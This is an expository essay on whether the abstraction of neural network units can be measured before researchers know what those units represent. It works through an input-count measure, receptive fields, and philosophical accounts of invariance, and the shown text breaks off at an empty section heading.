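# Whether abstraction in neural networks can be measured before knowing what each unit represents

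## Units, what they represent, and what "abstract" means

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function that chains together many small ones. Training adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs come close to the ones its developers want. Nobody decides in advance what each small part will compute, so researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out afterwards. One of the field's oldest observations is that, in networks that classify images, parts near the input respond to edges, while parts further in respond to eyes, wheels or whole faces. People describe the later parts as more abstract, and researchers would like to measure how abstract they are.

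A unit here means one neuron of a network, or another component with a single output number, that might carry a representation. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, for example, the input could be the 784 brightness values of a 28-by-28-pixel picture. The first layer of units takes these values as input, the second layer takes the outputs of the first, and so on up to ten final outputs, one per digit. Every connection into a unit has a weight, a number learned in training. The unit multiplies each incoming value by the connection's weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the total through an activation function. The result is the unit's activation. A common activation function, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

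*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a unit with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Its weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged, so the unit's activation is also 0.666. A second unit in the same layer, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has a weighted sum of about −3.02 for the same inputs, which ReLU turns into zero. A unit is active when its activation exceeds a threshold, which is zero in the simplest case.

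This arithmetic doesn't show what a unit responds to. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan proposed finding out by starting from a random picture and repeatedly changing its pixels to raise the unit's activation. Feucht and Bau recount that, in a network trained on digits, early units responded most strongly to lines and curves in particular positions, and late units to whole digits.

Some units are not neurons. The concepts a network computes with may be spread over several neurons, so many researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are non-zero at a time. Each number on that list is also a unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in language models are as sparse a set of building blocks as these learned units, so neurons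 remain a viable choice of unit.

### Carrier, content and role

Interpretability researchers often describe what they are looking for as "features", a word with two meanings. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that it sometimes means a part of the network, such as a neuron, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers make a similar distinction between the vehicle of a representation and its content. Here, the vehicle is the unit, and the content is the property, object or behaviour that the unit's activity stands for.

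In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) take up the philosopher Jerry Fodor's old problem of what gives a unit one content and not another. Suppose dogs reliably set off some internal state, and a horse in bad light sets it off too. The state might stand for dogs, which would make its response to the horse a mistake, or it might equally stand for "dog, or horse in bad light", with no mistake. A complete record of what sets the state off fits both readings. Landau and Keren try to decide between them by looking at function, meaning what the rest of the system does with the state.

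*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a language model that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the evangelist is John, and both times the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". The two questions look unrelated when simply listed as inputs, and an automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention the name.

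A unit's role is the kind of job it does, such as detecting a pattern or ignoring size, and a researcher can know the role without knowing the unit's exact content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares interpreting a network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with units in place of variables. Olah says the line y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are. That person lacks the line's content but can still see its role, which is to add a constant. A forum question, *Can we isolate neurons that recognize features*, proposes sorting units by role as a first step, for example into those that represent patterns in the input and those that rearrange data so that later layers can separate it more easily. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues do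 something similar for a language model, first asking what computation a neuron performs and only then whether the texts that activate it have similar meanings.

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. A famous example, which Cammarata revisits in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. As Tigges and colleagues note, whether a unit is polysemantic depends partly on what counts as a single concept. Researchers disagree about how common such units are.

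An attribution method estimates how much each input or earlier unit contributed to a unit's activity. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups these methods by technique. Some change an input, for example by covering part of a picture with a grey square, and measure how the result changes. Others compute how sensitive the result is to tiny changes in each input, and others fit a simple linear formula around one example and use its coefficients as the estimates. In the three-input sum above, the attribution is obvious because the third input supplies 0.606 of the 0.666, but across many layers different methods can give conflicting estimates for the same network and the same picture.

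### Abstraction, generality, invariance and depth

Textbooks tend to treat depth and abstraction as the same thing. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, describes each layer as transforming its input into a more abstract representation: edges in the first layer, simple structures of edges in the second, noses and eyes in the third, and a face in the fourth. An influential 2015 article by Yann LeCun and colleagues, which Landau and Keren quote, is only a little more careful, describing each new level as "a higher, slightly more abstract level" than the last. This works as a rough description of image classifiers but not as a definition of abstraction, which also gets confused with generality and invariance.

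Depth is the number of layers between the input and the unit. Generality is the share of training inputs that activate the unit, so a unit active on 300 of 60,000 pictures has a generality of 0.5%. Invariance means that the unit's response stays the same when a specified property of the input changes. Abstraction, the only one of the four terms whose definition refers to what a unit represents, is the selective removal of detail so that what remains represents something common to many inputs.

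A deeper unit isn't necessarily more abstract. Suppose we add a unit to the third layer of the digit network, with a weight of 1 on any one second-layer unit, zero on all the others and no bias. ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so the new unit repeats the old one's activation exactly and is no more abstract, despite being one layer deeper. This example is contrived, but depth and abstraction don't always increase together in real networks either. Feucht and Bau describe a network that generates pictures of scenes, in which units for recognisable parts, such as the tops of chairs, cluster near the beginning. That makes sense, because the last layers of such a network have to produce pixels.

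Generality and invariance also fail as definitions of abstraction. A unit with zero weights and a bias of 1 represents nothing, but it scores the maximum on both because it is active for every input and its response never changes.

A unit that responds to one person's face from any angle is a harder case. Neuroscientists have found something close to this in the human brain by recording single cells in epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes for medical reasons. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes one cell that fired in response to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but to none of 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. Such cells can also respond to the person's written name, or to the name spoken by a synthetic voice.

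A unit like that is highly invariant, but it is about as far from general as a useful unit can be, since almost no picture in an ordinary training set shows any given person. If the network were trained on that person's family album, the unit's generality would rise sharply without any change in what the unit does, so generality is always a property of a unit and a data set together. The unit is also abstract by the definition above, because the person's identity is common to many inputs. A thousand photographs are many inputs, even if they are only 0.1% of a million.

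The recordings also show that a cell can be selective without being invariant across pictures and words. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 cells that responded to exactly one picture. Only 86 of them also responded to the matching written name, and the other 228 did not.

*How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston cell stayed silent when Aniston stood next to Brad Pitt, but fired to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, without Aniston. So "Jennifer Aniston" may be the wrong label. If the cell represents something the two actresses share, it groups several people together, and one would have to judge its abstraction differently. CLIP, an artificial network that learned to match images with captions, has a similar candidate, a Spider-Man unit. In *Neuron Interpretation*,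 Feucht finds the comparison with brain cells a little strange, because CLIP's training already rewards linking pictures to high-level meanings.

A unit for brightness anywhere in the picture is the opposite case. In the digit network, this takes one first-layer unit with a weight of 1/784 on every pixel. Any picture that is not almost black makes it active, so its generality is close to 100%. It is more invariant than the face unit in one respect, because shuffling all 784 pixels at random does not change its response. Few people would call it abstract, but it is hard to say why, since it reduces 784 numbers to one and keeps something common to many inputs.

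The word "selective" is essential here. The face unit discards the angle and lighting but keeps the person's identity, which no single sum over pixels could do. The brightness unit discards everything that distinguishes a 3 from a 7 and keeps the overall brightness. The judgment that the face unit is more abstract rests partly on intuition. The amount of detail lost does not support it, and a measure that only counted how many pixels a unit depends on would rank the brightness unit highest.

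The four notions get confused because the properties they describe often increase together. If a unit that responds to faces seen from the front is changed to respond to profiles as well, it becomes more invariant and is active on more pictures, and computing its response usually takes another layer or two. But how general the unit is depends on how common its content is in the data, which is unrelated to how much detail the unit discards.

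A rival definition applies to a whole layer rather than to single units. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) borrow it from neuroscience in *How are linear representations learned?*. Suppose a network is shown red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting a layer's average activations for red circles from those for red squares gives a direction that encodes shape among red things. The same subtraction for blue things gives a second direction. They define abstraction as the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which equals 1 when the layer encodes shape in the same way for both colours. This is close to invariance as defined above, but applied to a direction across the layer.

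The definition also lets one prove or refute the link between abstraction and depth. Yang and colleagues show that abstraction improves with depth in simplified networks without activation functions. They also prove that activation functions such as ReLU weaken abstraction, so a layer's totals before ReLU are more abstract than its activations after. Depth is therefore one of several influences on abstraction, even under a definition fairly favorable to the textbook picture.

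### Why anyone wants a number

The *Neuron Persona Library* examined 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open language model with 36 layers and 12,288 neurons in the examined block of each layer. A person spending one minute on each neuron, day and night, would need about ten months. The library automated the work by raising and lowering each neuron's activation, asking the model who it was, and having another language model label the replies. No human has checked the labels, so it is unclear whether they are right.

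A measure of abstraction would let researchers compare two units, two layers, or the same layer early and late in training without reading descriptions of either. It could also show where in a network the high-level concepts are, so people who want to detect or alter one know where to look. There is some evidence that such a measure is useful. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell squares from circles using a network's activations for red shapes only, then tested it on blue ones. Its error rate fell as their abstraction score rose. However, to compute that score, someone must first name the concept and sort the examples by it, and nobody has a trustworthy name for what most of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B represent. Can researchers correctly measure how abstract a unit's representation is before they know what it represents?

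## Measuring abstraction by counting the inputs a unit depends on

Joshua Clancy proposes such a measure in *What's in the Box?!*, an essay posted by May 2024 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss AI safety. The essay sets out a theory of how trained networks divide up their work. Clancy, who studied economics before data science, compares a network to an economy in which units specialise in whatever improves the network's outputs. The essay reports no experiments. Clancy fairly points out that physics also began with theory and too little data, but the measure is still supported only by reasoning.

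Clancy wants to judge whether one unit is more abstract than another. The essay describes abstraction as selectively compressing the input into variables the network can act on. It then makes this description precise in three steps, ending with something a computer could count.

### From entropy to a count

The starting point is entropy, which measures how uncertain a value is before anyone sees it. If a signal X takes the value x with probability P(x), its entropy is

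H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

and the unit of measurement is the bit. A pixel with 256 equally likely brightness levels has an entropy of 8 bits, and a pixel that is always black has an entropy of zero. Abstraction, in Clancy's first definition, turns a signal X into a signal Y with H(Y) < H(X).

Practically every unit in every network performs abstraction in this sense, including the unit that adds up brightness. A trained network usually computes a fixed function of its input, and the output of a fixed function can never have more entropy than the input. The two are equal only if every possible input gives a different output. A ReLU unit outputs zero for every picture that leaves it inactive, so its output nearly always has less entropy than the input. Clancy therefore compares units by how much entropy falls relative to the input.

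That comparison can rate a unit as more abstract just because it is on less often, a problem the essay does not discuss. If a unit is simply on or off, its entropy depends only on how often it is on. The entropy is 1 bit for a unit that is on for half of all pictures, about 0.47 bits at 10%, and about 0.08 bits at 1%. If two units read the same pixels, one that is on for 1% of pictures would count as more abstract than one that is on for 10%, whatever they respond to. The score would also change with the data set.

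Clancy wants to keep abstraction separate from this kind of frequency, which belongs to generality, and writes the set of training inputs that activate a unit as

s = { x ∈ X | f(x) > θ }

where X is the training set, f(x) is the unit's activation and θ is the threshold. Clancy considers using all possible inputs instead of the training set, so that generality would no longer depend on the data, but rejects the idea because nobody could measure it. Even for the small digit pictures, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, the number of possible inputs has 1,889 digits.

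The second definition replaces entropy with bandwidth, written B, and takes a ratio:

A = B(relevant input) : B(unit's output)

Clancy gives no formula for B. It most naturally means the number of bits a signal can carry, whether or not it uses them all. On that reading, the score no longer depends on how often the unit is active. The numerator covers only the part of the input relevant to the unit. This input is always that of the whole network, even for a unit that reads from the layer just below, so that units in different layers can be compared on one scale.

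For a unit with a single, definite content, Clancy suggests using the input count as a practical stand-in for this ratio. To find it, one traces back from the active unit to the earlier units that activated it, then to the units that activated those, and so on until every path ends at a pixel. This produces a tree whose leaves are the pixels that helped to activate the unit. The input count, which Clancy calls the "external local input", is the number of leaves. If all pixels carry the same number of bits, and so do all units' outputs, the ratio is the input count multiplied by a constant, so both rank units in the same order.

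### A worked example

This made-up example illustrates the ratio, since the essay contains no worked figures. Suppose a unit detects a vertical edge in a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. It reads 9 pixels of 8 bits each, or 72 bits, and outputs one bit, so it scores 72:1. A second unit detects a horizontal edge in a neighbouring patch and also scores 72:1. A corner detector in the next layer is active only when both edge detectors are. Its tree has 18 leaves, or 144 bits, and it also outputs one bit, so it scores 144:1.

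The corner detector directly receives only two bits, one from each edge detector. Measured from these inputs, it would score 2:1 and look far less abstract than the edges it combines, so Clancy measures from the network's own input. Each pixel counts only once, so if the two patches overlapped by three pixels, the corner detector would depend on 15 pixels and score 120:1.

The corner has twice the score of either edge but is less general. If each edge appears in 10% of the training pictures, independently of the other, the corner appears in 1%, a tenth as many. Clancy concludes that in any chain of units that each require a combination of patterns, every unit is more abstract and less general than the one before it. This differs from everyday usage, in which "animal" is both more abstract and more general than "dog". In the essay, units that respond to any one of several alternatives make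 abstract representations general again.

The one-bit output is a simplification. Networks often store an activation in 16 bits, which would make the two scores 4.5:1 and 9:1. The corner detector would still score twice as high as the edge detector, so the output size doesn't affect the comparison as long as it is the same for every unit.

Dividing by the size of the output doesn't remove the problem that a bare count of pixels would have with the brightness unit. This unit reads all 784 pixels of a digit picture, or 6,272 bits. The sum of their brightness values can be any whole number from 0 to 199,920, which takes about 18 bits to write down, so the score is about 350:1. A unit that only indicates whether the sum exceeds some level has a one-bit output and scores 6,272:1, over forty times the score of the corner detector.

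### What the calculation needs

Counting a real unit's inputs requires deciding which pixels helped to activate it. Researchers have long done something similar with image networks, for reasons unrelated to abstraction. Many of these networks are convolutional, so each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it.

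The size of the receptive field follows from the network's design. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a formula for a network with a single path from input to output. For a layer l whose units read patches k_l wide, and in which neighbouring units' patches lie s_l pixels apart, the width of the receptive field after L layers is

r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · s_(l−1)

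where the sum runs over all L layers. With patches three wide and one pixel apart, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 7 after three. In two dimensions that means 9, 25 and 49 pixels. The calculation uses no weights and no data, so one can carry it out before the network exists.

However, some pixels in the receptive field affect the unit more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by counting routes through the network. If a network has four layers above a single row of pixels, and each unit reads two neighbouring positions in the layer below, five pixels can reach the top unit, by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 routes respectively. With equal weights and no activation functions, a pixel's influence is proportional to its number of routes, and as layers are added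 the distribution of influence approaches a bell curve, with most of the effect coming from pixels near the middle.

The effective receptive field, as Luo and colleagues define it, contains only the pixels with a non-negligible influence on a unit. They measure influence by the gradient, which is the unit's sensitivity to tiny changes in a pixel. They set the gradient at the chosen unit to 1 and at all its neighbours to 0, then work backwards through the layers to get a gradient for every pixel. Because the gradient usually depends on the picture, they average over many pictures. In one set of experiments they then counted every pixel whose influence exceeded 4.55% of the influence at the centre, which is effectively a count of the inputs the unit depends on.

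Counting the inputs a unit depends on requires choosing an attribution method, a threshold of influence and a sample of inputs, all of which can be done before knowing what the unit represents. Luo and colleagues computed effective receptive fields for networks with random weights and random inputs, where the units had no learned content. But Clancy doubts that the count correctly measures abstraction unless we know something about the unit's role.

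The choice of threshold affects the result. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025), a study of networks that predict how the fine structure of a material changes, also counts pixels by their gradients, but includes every pixel above 1% of the largest one. If influence follows a two-dimensional bell curve, the number of pixels above a fraction t of the peak is proportional to ln(1/t). Lowering the threshold from 4.55% to 1% therefore increases the count by about half, even though the unit is unchanged. If every unit's influence has the same shape, this does little harm because all the counts grow by the same factor. But a unit with a few strong inputs and many weak ones can go from having a lower count than another unit to having a higher one when the threshold drops.

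The count also depends on the attribution method. When a unit with ReLU is inactive, tiny changes to the picture normally leave its activation at zero, so its gradient is zero for every pixel. Luo and colleagues encountered this in their experiments. A method that covers patches of the picture might activate the same unit and so find some influence. Clancy avoids this disagreement between methods by counting leaves only while the unit is active, but still expects any attribution method to be only approximate, because very many different inputs can activate a unit and a complete tree would require samples from the whole range.

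### Cases that strain the measure

An obvious test is a unit whose output never changes, which researchers call a dead unit. The edge detector would be dead if its bias were so low that no picture could make it active. If B means entropy, the dead unit scores 72:0, which is unbounded, so a unit that does nothing would count as the most abstract in the network. If B means capacity, it scores 72:1, the same as a working edge detector. If the numerator includes only pixels with some influence on the output, the numerator is zero, because no pixel has any.

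Clancy's rule of counting only while the unit is active would leave the dead unit without a score. But it doesn't help with the unit that has zero weights and a bias of 1, which is always active and also has zero entropy.

An easy partial fix for this problem is to require that a unit's output vary before scoring it, which takes no knowledge of what the unit represents. But if B means entropy, nearly dead units remain a problem. A one-bit unit that reads nine pixels and is active on one picture in a million has an entropy of about 0.00002 bits. If its input is 72 bits, it would score over three million to one. It is better to define B as the unit's capacity, and to base the numerator on the inputs that influence the unit rather than on all the inputs connected to it.

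Abstraction is harder to measure this way in networks without convolutions. In the digit network, every first-layer unit is connected to all 784 pixels, so counting connections gives each one the same score, 6,272:1. Every unit in the later layers gets that score too if the layers are fully connected. Only the threshold can distinguish a first-layer unit for a short stroke from a last-layer unit for the digit 7.

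A first-layer unit might have a weight of 1 on nine pixels and a weight of 0.03 on each of the other 775. When the unit is active, the gradient for each pixel is its weight, so the attribution is not in dispute. With a threshold at 1% of the largest gradient, the input count is 784 and the score is 6,272:1. With a threshold at 4.55%, the count is 9 and the score is 72:1. The higher threshold excludes the 775 weak inputs, yet on an evenly grey picture they together contribute more than two and a half times as much as the nine strong ones (775 × 0.03 = 23.25, against 9). A threshold applied to each pixel separately can therefore discard most of what activates the unit.

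Clancy describes a related difficulty in networks without convolutions, where a unit that detects circles probably relies on a group of units that together encode where things are in the picture. If the tree includes the whole group, it reaches every pixel and becomes what Clancy calls "rather unhelpful". Including only the part of the group that concerns the circle's location requires someone to understand the group first. Clancy also recommends pruning the network before measuring, which means removing connections that contribute little and training the network again. Pruning would shorten the trees, but it needs its own threshold, and the resulting count describes the pruned network, not the original.

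Even in an untrained network, where the units have random weights and have learned nothing, nearly every unit has many inputs and one output. Clancy accepts the implication that, if abstraction is compression and the input count measures it, abstraction should increase with depth "irrespective of what a neuron represents".

The growth can be very large. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *receptive field*, a software library for these calculations, list receptive fields 483 pixels wide for ResNet-50, 1,027 for ResNet-101 and 1,507 for ResNet-152, three versions of a well-known image network named for their approximate number of layers. Training doesn't change these figures. They all exceed the usual 224-pixel width of these networks' input pictures, so a unit at the end of any of the three can draw on practically the whole picture. At that point the count of connected pixels can't grow any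 further, so it can no longer distinguish one late unit from another.

Counting only influential pixels slows the growth but doesn't stop it. For layers that read 3-by-3 patches with equal weights, Luo and colleagues' formula implies that about 65 of the 121 pixels in the receptive field exceed the 4.55% threshold after five layers, and about 259 of 1,681 after twenty. The count quadruples when the depth does, even though the network was never trained. In their measurements on artificial networks, the width of the effective receptive field grew as the number of layers to the power of 0.56, close to the 0.5 that the theory predicts.

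Luo and colleagues report that some deep networks start with a small effective receptive field that grows during training. A count based on influence therefore reflects something about the weights, unlike a count of connections. But an increase shows only that the unit has come to use more of the picture. It might be learning to recognise larger objects or picking up the colour of the background.

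Clancy's measures apply only to networks that have already learned to do their task well, so they exclude untrained networks by assumption. This is reasonable for a theory about trained networks, but it means that using the count requires assuming the compression is useful, which is most of what one would want to find out. Clancy comes close to saying so when discussing classifiers early in training, which discard a lot of information by reducing a large picture to a few outputs, but do it badly.

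### What the bare count measures

The input count measures how much of the network's input can change a unit's activation by more than a chosen amount. It can rule out some interpretations of a unit. In an image network, for example, if only nine neighbouring pixels ever influence a unit, that unit cannot be recognising whole faces. A high count does not show that a unit recognises faces, because a brightness detector or a unit with random weights can also depend on the whole picture.

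Whether a low input count rules out abstraction depends on what the inputs are. Individual pixels carry little meaning, so recognising anything complex takes many of them. The inputs to a language model are words or pieces of words, so a unit that responds to the single word "jealousy" could represent an abstract idea while depending on only one input.

The count can differ from abstraction because of the last of Clancy's three steps. The ratio refers to the part of the input that is *relevant* to what the unit represents, but the count replaces this with the part that *influences* the unit. For example, uneven lighting may greatly change a face detector's activation without being part of what the detector represents, and the count still includes the pixels it affects.

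## The objection that the count needs an interpretation first

Much of Clancy's discussion of abstraction concerns units whose input count must be interpreted differently from that of an ordinary pattern detector. Clancy finds four such cases. In each, it seems that a researcher must know what the unit does, and perhaps what it represents, before the count is meaningful.

### Ignoring a difference and grouping by it

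Unlike a corner detector, which activates only when all its parts are present, a trigger unit activates when any one of several alternatives is present. Suppose one detector responds to a dog's head facing left and another to a dog's head facing right, and either is enough to activate a third unit. The third unit's output doesn't show which way the dog faces. Clancy calls this invariance and treats the dog's direction as noise, meaning a dimension that makes no difference to what the unit represents.

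Suppose detectors for dogs, whales and bats feed a unit that is active for any mammal. This unit's output also loses the information about which detector was active. But Clancy argues that these alternatives help define what the unit represents, because the class of mammals consists of dogs, whales, bats and the rest, whereas the places where a cup might stand don't help define a cup.

According to Clancy, information theorists don't usually count removing noise as reducing bandwidth. A unit that removes only noise therefore hasn't compressed anything relevant and is no more abstract than the units that feed it, whereas a unit that groups its inputs into a class is. Clancy calls this conclusion annoying, because researchers may have to tell the two kinds of trigger unit apart before measuring either, and invites readers to disagree.

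A unit's score can depend on which pixels we count. Suppose unit U is active when any of three lower detectors is active. The detectors read separate patches of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels, or 83 pixels in total. With 8 bits per pixel and one-bit outputs, the detectors' ratios of input bits to output bits are 72:1, 200:1 and 392:1. If we count every pixel that can ever help activate U, it scores 664:1. If we count only the pixels that activated U on a particular picture, and only one detector is active on that picture, U gets the same score as that detector.

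Suppose the three detectors respond to a small, a medium and a large round paw print. If the training pictures come from a camera held at varying heights, the three sizes are the same kind of print seen from different distances, and U responds to it regardless of size. If the camera is always at the same height, the small prints belong to domestic cats, the medium ones to leopards and the large ones to lions, and U groups three kinds of animal.

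The connections and weights up to U are the same in both cases, and so are the pixel counts. If each size of print appears in 2% of the pictures, and never together with another, U's generality is also 6% in both. Yet on Clancy's account, U is more abstract than its detectors only when the camera height is fixed. A procedure that uses only these connections, weights and counts would have the same input in both cases, so it could not distinguish them. The cases differ in how the pictures were produced, and perhaps in what later layers do with U's output.

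### Responses, framing signals and continuous groups

Clancy divides a network into an input side, whose units are best described by what they recognise, and an output side, whose units are best described by what they cause. A unit's side depends on whether it is useful to the network because it recognises a situation or because of its effects.

A network that steers a walking robot with twelve motors might have one unit that makes the robot run, influencing all twelve motors, and another that bends the left knee, influencing one. Both units may depend on the whole camera picture, in which case their input counts are equal. For units on the output side of the network, Clancy instead counts the outputs each one influences, so the running unit scores twelve times as high as the knee unit. Clancy compares units like the running one to a chief executive whose order leaves out the details, which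 lower levels of the company add as they carry it out.

A unit that becomes active at the sight of a predator and makes the robot run has a large count in both directions. Clancy says that the step from recognition to response is neither compression nor expansion, since it links two different messages in the form "if x, do y". The two counts therefore belong to different scales, and a researcher has to know whether a unit is on the recognition side or the response side before choosing which count to use. Clancy also expects the boundary to be gradual in many networks, so some units would not clearly belong to one side.

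Framing signals can distort the input count. Suppose a nose detector reads a patch of 15 by 15 pixels and a face detector reads 60 by 60, including the nose. In a blurred picture the nose may be hard to make out alone, but if the network has already recognised a face, a signal from the face detector can help activate the nose detector. Tracing the nose detector's inputs then leads through the face detector to all of its pixels, so the nose detector's input count rises from 225 to 3,600, the same as the face detector's. (In a network without loops, this can happen only if the nose detector is in a later layer than the face detector.) Clancy concedes that following every such signal would make the measure "essentially useless" in complex networks.

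Clancy suggests treating the face signal as a separate message. The nostrils and the shadow of the bridge are internal clues to a nose, and the face around it is an external one, so only the pixels that provide the internal clues should count. But this division appears to require knowing that the unit represents a nose. If the unit represented the middle of a face, the rest of the face would be an internal clue, and 3,600 would be the right count.

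The remaining case is a group of units whose activations vary smoothly and represent something only in combination. A network that catches a ball, for example, has to track the ball's position, speed and size, and it may spread these quantities over many units so that no single unit represents any of them. Suppose ten such units each take a whole digit-sized picture of 6,272 bits as input and output 16 bits. Each unit scores 392:1, but the group outputs 160 bits and scores about 39:1. With five hundred units, each still scores 392:1, but the group outputs 8,000 bits, more than the picture contains. Clancy therefore allows that such groups can raise, lower or preserve abstraction, even though each unit seems to compress its input. The count has to apply to the group, so someone must first decide which units belong together, a problem Clancy leaves open.

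### The objection in four premises

After going through these cases, Clancy asks whether one would have to know what each unit represents beforehand and, if so, "wouldn't that render the entire exercise moot?" Clancy doesn't set this worry out as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it with four premises:

1. The correct measure of a unit's abstraction depends on the unit's role.
2. A unit's role depends on its content.
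3. Researchers do not know the contents of units in advance.
4. If they did, the measure would tell them nothing new.

The first three premises imply that nobody can correctly measure abstraction in a network before interpreting it, and the fourth implies that there is no reason to measure it afterward. Clancy replies that researchers could average the count over training examples and work out roles from partial clues.

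Premise 3 is a factual claim about what interpretability research can currently do, while the other three can be tested by argument and example.

### Whether the correct measure depends on the role

The quickest way to avoid premise 1 is to define abstraction as the input count. U then has the same score however the camera was set up, and nobody needs to know what U does to compute it. But the score is then correct by definition for every unit, so it can't be used to determine whether a unit is abstract in the sense people cared about. The brightness unit would be more abstract than the corner detector, and the nose detector with a framing signal would be exactly as abstract as the face detector. It would be clearer to keep calling this number an input count.

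A less arbitrary way is to argue that some differences in role don't affect abstraction. For U, the argument would be that ignoring size is as much a kind of abstraction as grouping animals is. Both are kinds of abstraction on the account the philosopher Cameron Buckner gives in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018).

Buckner starts from a passage by John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this because nobody can picture such a triangle. A possible answer is that the mind leaves out whatever is irrelevant to being a triangle, but Buckner complains that the classical empiricists never described a mechanism for doing this. Buckner finds one in convolutional networks, which contain pooling units.

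In such a network, each filter unit detects a feature in one position or orientation. A pooling unit takes the outputs of several neighbouring filter units and, in the most common version, passes on the largest. If three filter units for a line in slightly different places output 0, 0.7 and 0.1, the pooling unit outputs 0.7. The next layer therefore receives the line's approximate position but not its exact one. Over many layers, filtering and pooling can produce similar outputs for a cat seen from the front and a cat seen from behind, even though the front view may be closer, pixel by pixel, to a front view of a dog.

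Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction. Computer vision researchers call differences that make something harder to recognise, such as those in size, position and rotation, "nuisance variation". Buckner defines one representation as more abstract than another, relative to a range of classification tasks, if it is more tolerant of the nuisance variation that those tasks require a system to overcome.

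A pooling unit of this sort is one of Clancy's trigger units, and it ignores the kind of differences that Clancy calls noise. Buckner therefore attributes abstraction to a component that Clancy says leaves the level of abstraction unchanged.

Research on vision gives Buckner some support. *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance* (2019) describes a well-established pattern in the primate brain, where changes in an object's size, position or lighting strongly affect responses in early visual areas but have less and less effect in later ones. Neuroscientists have proposed this growing tolerance as a key mechanism of object recognition. But Clancy also thinks invariance is often very valuable, so the finding doesn't settle whether invariance should count as abstraction.

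If abstraction is the selective removal of detail, Buckner has the better case. U discards the size of the print and keeps its shape, which many pictures share. Clancy excludes invariance by counting only *relevant* information. The entropy formula itself doesn't support this exclusion, because merging three equally common sizes into one output loses as much information as merging three equally common animals.

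It is also doubtful that what one unit ignores is noise for the whole network. Buckner cites Hong and colleagues (2016), who found that information about nuisance properties such as position and size was most accessible in the deepest layers of image networks. If so, a unit may stop responding to size while others in the same layer pass that information on.

Still, Clancy's distinction captures the step up to a wider category that people have in mind when they call "mammal" more abstract than "dog". A unit for mammals represents a category that no unit for a single species represents, whereas a unit for small paw prints and a unit for paw prints of any size both represent paw prints.

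Buckner's definition can cover that step too, because what counts as nuisance depends on the task. *An Empirical Evaluation of Current Convolutional Architectures' Ability to Manage Nuisance Location* (2015) explains that an object's location and scale are nuisances if the goal is to name its class regardless of them. *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (2018) applies this in a training method that splits the information about an input into two parts, one with everything needed to predict a chosen label and one with the rest. The size of a paw print belongs in the second part if the label is "paw print", but in the first if the label is the species and the camera height is fixed. For a network that only has to tell mammals from birds, the difference between a dog and a whale is also a nuisance.

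If Buckner is right, researchers can say that U is more abstract than its detectors, relative to a task for which the differences between the prints don't matter, without first deciding whether U ignores size or groups animals. The contrast between invariance and grouping then no longer supports premise 1. This weakens the objection considerably, because that was the case in which identical wiring seemed to need two different scores.

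However, this doesn't help the input count much, because the count is a poor measure of tolerance. U and a unit that accepts the small paw print in any of three separate places each accept three variants, but U depends on 83 pixels and the other unit on 27. Buckner's definition also compares whole ways of representing things and gives no number for a single unit. It requires a list of tasks, which is easy to supply for a network trained to sort pictures into twenty classes but hard for a language model trained on all kinds of text. And it doesn't help with responses, framing signals or continuous groups, so those three cases still support premise 1.

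Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, criticises Buckner's account with an argument from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. A red triangle resembles a red square in colour and a green triangle in shape, so resemblance alone doesn't determine which of them it belongs with. We also have to say in what respect the members of a group are alike. If that respect is just a resemblance to earlier examples, the same question arises about those examples, and so on without end. Simply saying that the respect is redness assumes the general idea that the grouping was meant to explain.

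For U, this would mean that calling the three prints one pattern at different sizes already assumes that shape is what matters. A critic could conclude that even tolerance can't be defined without first knowing what the unit represents. But Lopes is arguing about where concepts come from, particularly concepts exact enough for logical reasoning, and a researcher who measures tolerance doesn't have to explain that. The researcher enlarges a picture and checks whether the unit's response changes. In choosing what to change, the researcher also chooses the respect in which the pictures are compared. The result depends on that choice, but the researcher can make it without knowing what the unit represents.

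### Finding the role without the content

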